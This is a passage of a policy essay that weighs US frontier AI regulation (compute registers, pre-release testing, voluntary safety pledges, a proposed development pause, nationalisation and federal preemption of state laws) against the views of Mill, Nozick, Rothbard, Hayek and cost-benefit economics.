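SB 1047 included a requirement similar to Mill's register of poison sales. According to Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation*, the bill would have made companies that rent out computing power verify the identity and purpose of customers who wanted a large amount of it for training AI. Legislators left this requirement out of SB 53.

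The rule would have covered people building powerful models, but not people using existing ones to plan a crime. It therefore posed little threat to ordinary users' privacy, but it would not have stopped a customer from asking a finished model for help with a virus. A register of such requests would be more useful, though it would intrude much more on users' privacy.

Nozick's principle about further wrong decisions counts against requiring either register, because selling computing power or answers harms nobody unless the buyer later decides to do wrong. Neither Nozick's nor Rothbard's principles rule out a company voluntarily keeping a register and refusing customers who won't sign it.

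### Testing and permission before release

No American law requires a company to get federal approval before it releases a frontier model. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, sets up a voluntary system. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Participating developers give the government 30 days of early access to such a model before they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

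The test for covered models measures only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that is excellent at virology but poor at hacking. The benchmarks are also classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether the rule applies. This conflicts with Hayek's view that a free society needs rules people can know in advance.

In September, President Trump and several technology executives signed an accord that includes independent audits and protection against AI systems accidentally getting into other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that each would form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026)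 notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Even Rothbard could not object to these agreements if they are really voluntary, but it is hard to be sure that they are. The same government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and used export controls against two of its models, so another company might reasonably sign to avoid similar treatment. Under a published law, a company at least knows what happens if it refuses to comply.

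The first version of the RAISE Act would have let the developer decide whether to release its model and defend that choice later. Under a licensing system, the developer must wait for officials to approve the release. Suppose officials examine 20 new models a year, one of which is dangerous. If their tests catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fail 10% of safe ones, they will refuse an average of 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year.

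An economist could accept two mistaken refusals for each correct one if a catastrophe would be bad enough. Rothbard could not, because most of the refused developers would have done nothing wrong. Nozick might, if releasing an unexamined model was itself too risky. In that case, the public would probably owe the wrongly refused developers no more than it owed the owner of the dangerous factory.

### A pause that Nozick could accept and an economist could reject

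The bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would stop advanced AI development throughout the United States before any model had hurt anyone. If training the next generation of models carried a 10% chance of killing everybody, it would be like playing Russian roulette with a ten-chambered revolver, and Nozick would certainly let people stop it.

If a one-year pause reduced the risk only to 9.8%, because safety researchers learned little in that time, it would prevent 16 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. If the new models would have saved everyone who dies in that year, as Matthew Barnett's calculation assumes, the pause would also lead to 56 million deaths, so an economist who counted only people alive today would reject it. That assumption is very generous to AI, but the economist could still reject such an ineffective pause on a less generous one.

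The two tests differ because they count different losses. A pause could delay a medicine that would have saved a sick person, and the economist counts that death as much as the death of a stranger harmed by AI. For Nozick, the sick person has no right to a medicine that nobody has invented, and a pause leaves him no worse off than he is now. His hope of a cure therefore can't justify risking the lives of strangers who haven't agreed to the risk.

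Nozick's view and the economist's also differ on when the pause should end. On Nozick's view, people may stop the training for as long as it remains too dangerous, so a fixed one-year pause makes little sense. For the economist, the value of the pause depends on what happens during the year. If researchers could cut the risk from 10% to 8%, the pause would prevent 160 million expected deaths and easily pass the economist's test.

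The positions can also be reversed. The developer whose model gives each of the world's 8 billion people a 1-in-10-million chance of death causes 800 expected deaths, worth $8 billion at $10 million a life. If a week's delay would remove the danger at a cost of $1 billion, an economist would require it. A follower of Nozick who thinks such tiny risks violate nobody's rights would have no grounds to require the delay.

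Mill's objection to keeping goods from buyers applies less strongly to a pause on AI training than to Maine's ban on alcohol, which took away something people were already drinking. A pause would leave existing models on sale. But Mill would want to know why testing and security rules weren't enough, and why a developer who could show that its next model was safe should also have to stop.

### State ownership

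Nationalisation would take the companies from their owners whether or not they had been careless. One economic argument for it is that a single owner would have no domestic rival to race. But it would still have foreign rivals, and the armed forces would have an even stronger claim on its models.

Under Nozick's theory, the state has no right to take over and run an AI company, because no citizen has such a right to transfer to it. If my neighbour runs a dangerous factory, I may be entitled to make him stop, but not to run it myself. A factory that is too dangerous for him to run also doesn't become safe when the government runs it.

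Mill worried more about power than property. He wrote in *On Liberty* that if the railways, banks, universities and large companies all became branches of the government, the country would be free only in name, even with a free press and an elected legislature. A government that owned the only frontier models would control much of what those institutions now do.

### One national law or fifty

Free-market writers have attacked the state laws partly because of who passed them. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer accuse California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing costly rules on the rest of the country. Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that states were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and that Sacramento and Albany should not make policy for the nation.

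Most of those bills have nothing to do with catastrophes. California, New York and Illinois use the same basic template for frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer who reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too, so complying with all three laws costs little more than complying with the strictest. But this supports Thierer's other point, because the strictest state then sets the rule for everyone.

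Friedman preferred state governments to Washington because a citizen who disliked his state's laws could move to another. An AI company can't escape a state's law so easily, because the law may still apply if the company does business there. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises any company that develops frontier models and does business in New York to check whether the act covers it. Illinois's SB 315 prevents the same problem on a smaller scale by barring the state's cities and counties from regulating AI.

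*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy 2025), from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that the Constitution bars states from burdening interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefits, and that bills in California and New York risked doing so. Under its approach, states could still punish harmful uses of AI within their borders.

A test that counts only local benefits undercounts a state law's protection from catastrophe, which mostly benefits people in other states. Suppose the Illinois law costs developers $40 million a year and prevents $500 million of expected harm across the United States. Illinois has under 4% of the population, so its residents get about $19 million of the benefit. The law would fail the test even though its national benefit far exceeds its cost. An economist would conclude that Congress should pass it.

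Congress has not done so, nor has it overridden the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, though that suit challenges Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state laws. That seems right for an executive order alone, since the power to override a state law has to come from Congress or the Constitution.

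In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about advanced AI. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and a developer's duties would depend on its size.

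Free-market opinion is less hostile to the content of these rules than to states setting them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. A classical liberal who shares that view could accept a federal law that replaced the three state laws with similar duties, but would have much less reason to accept one that removed them for three years without replacing them.
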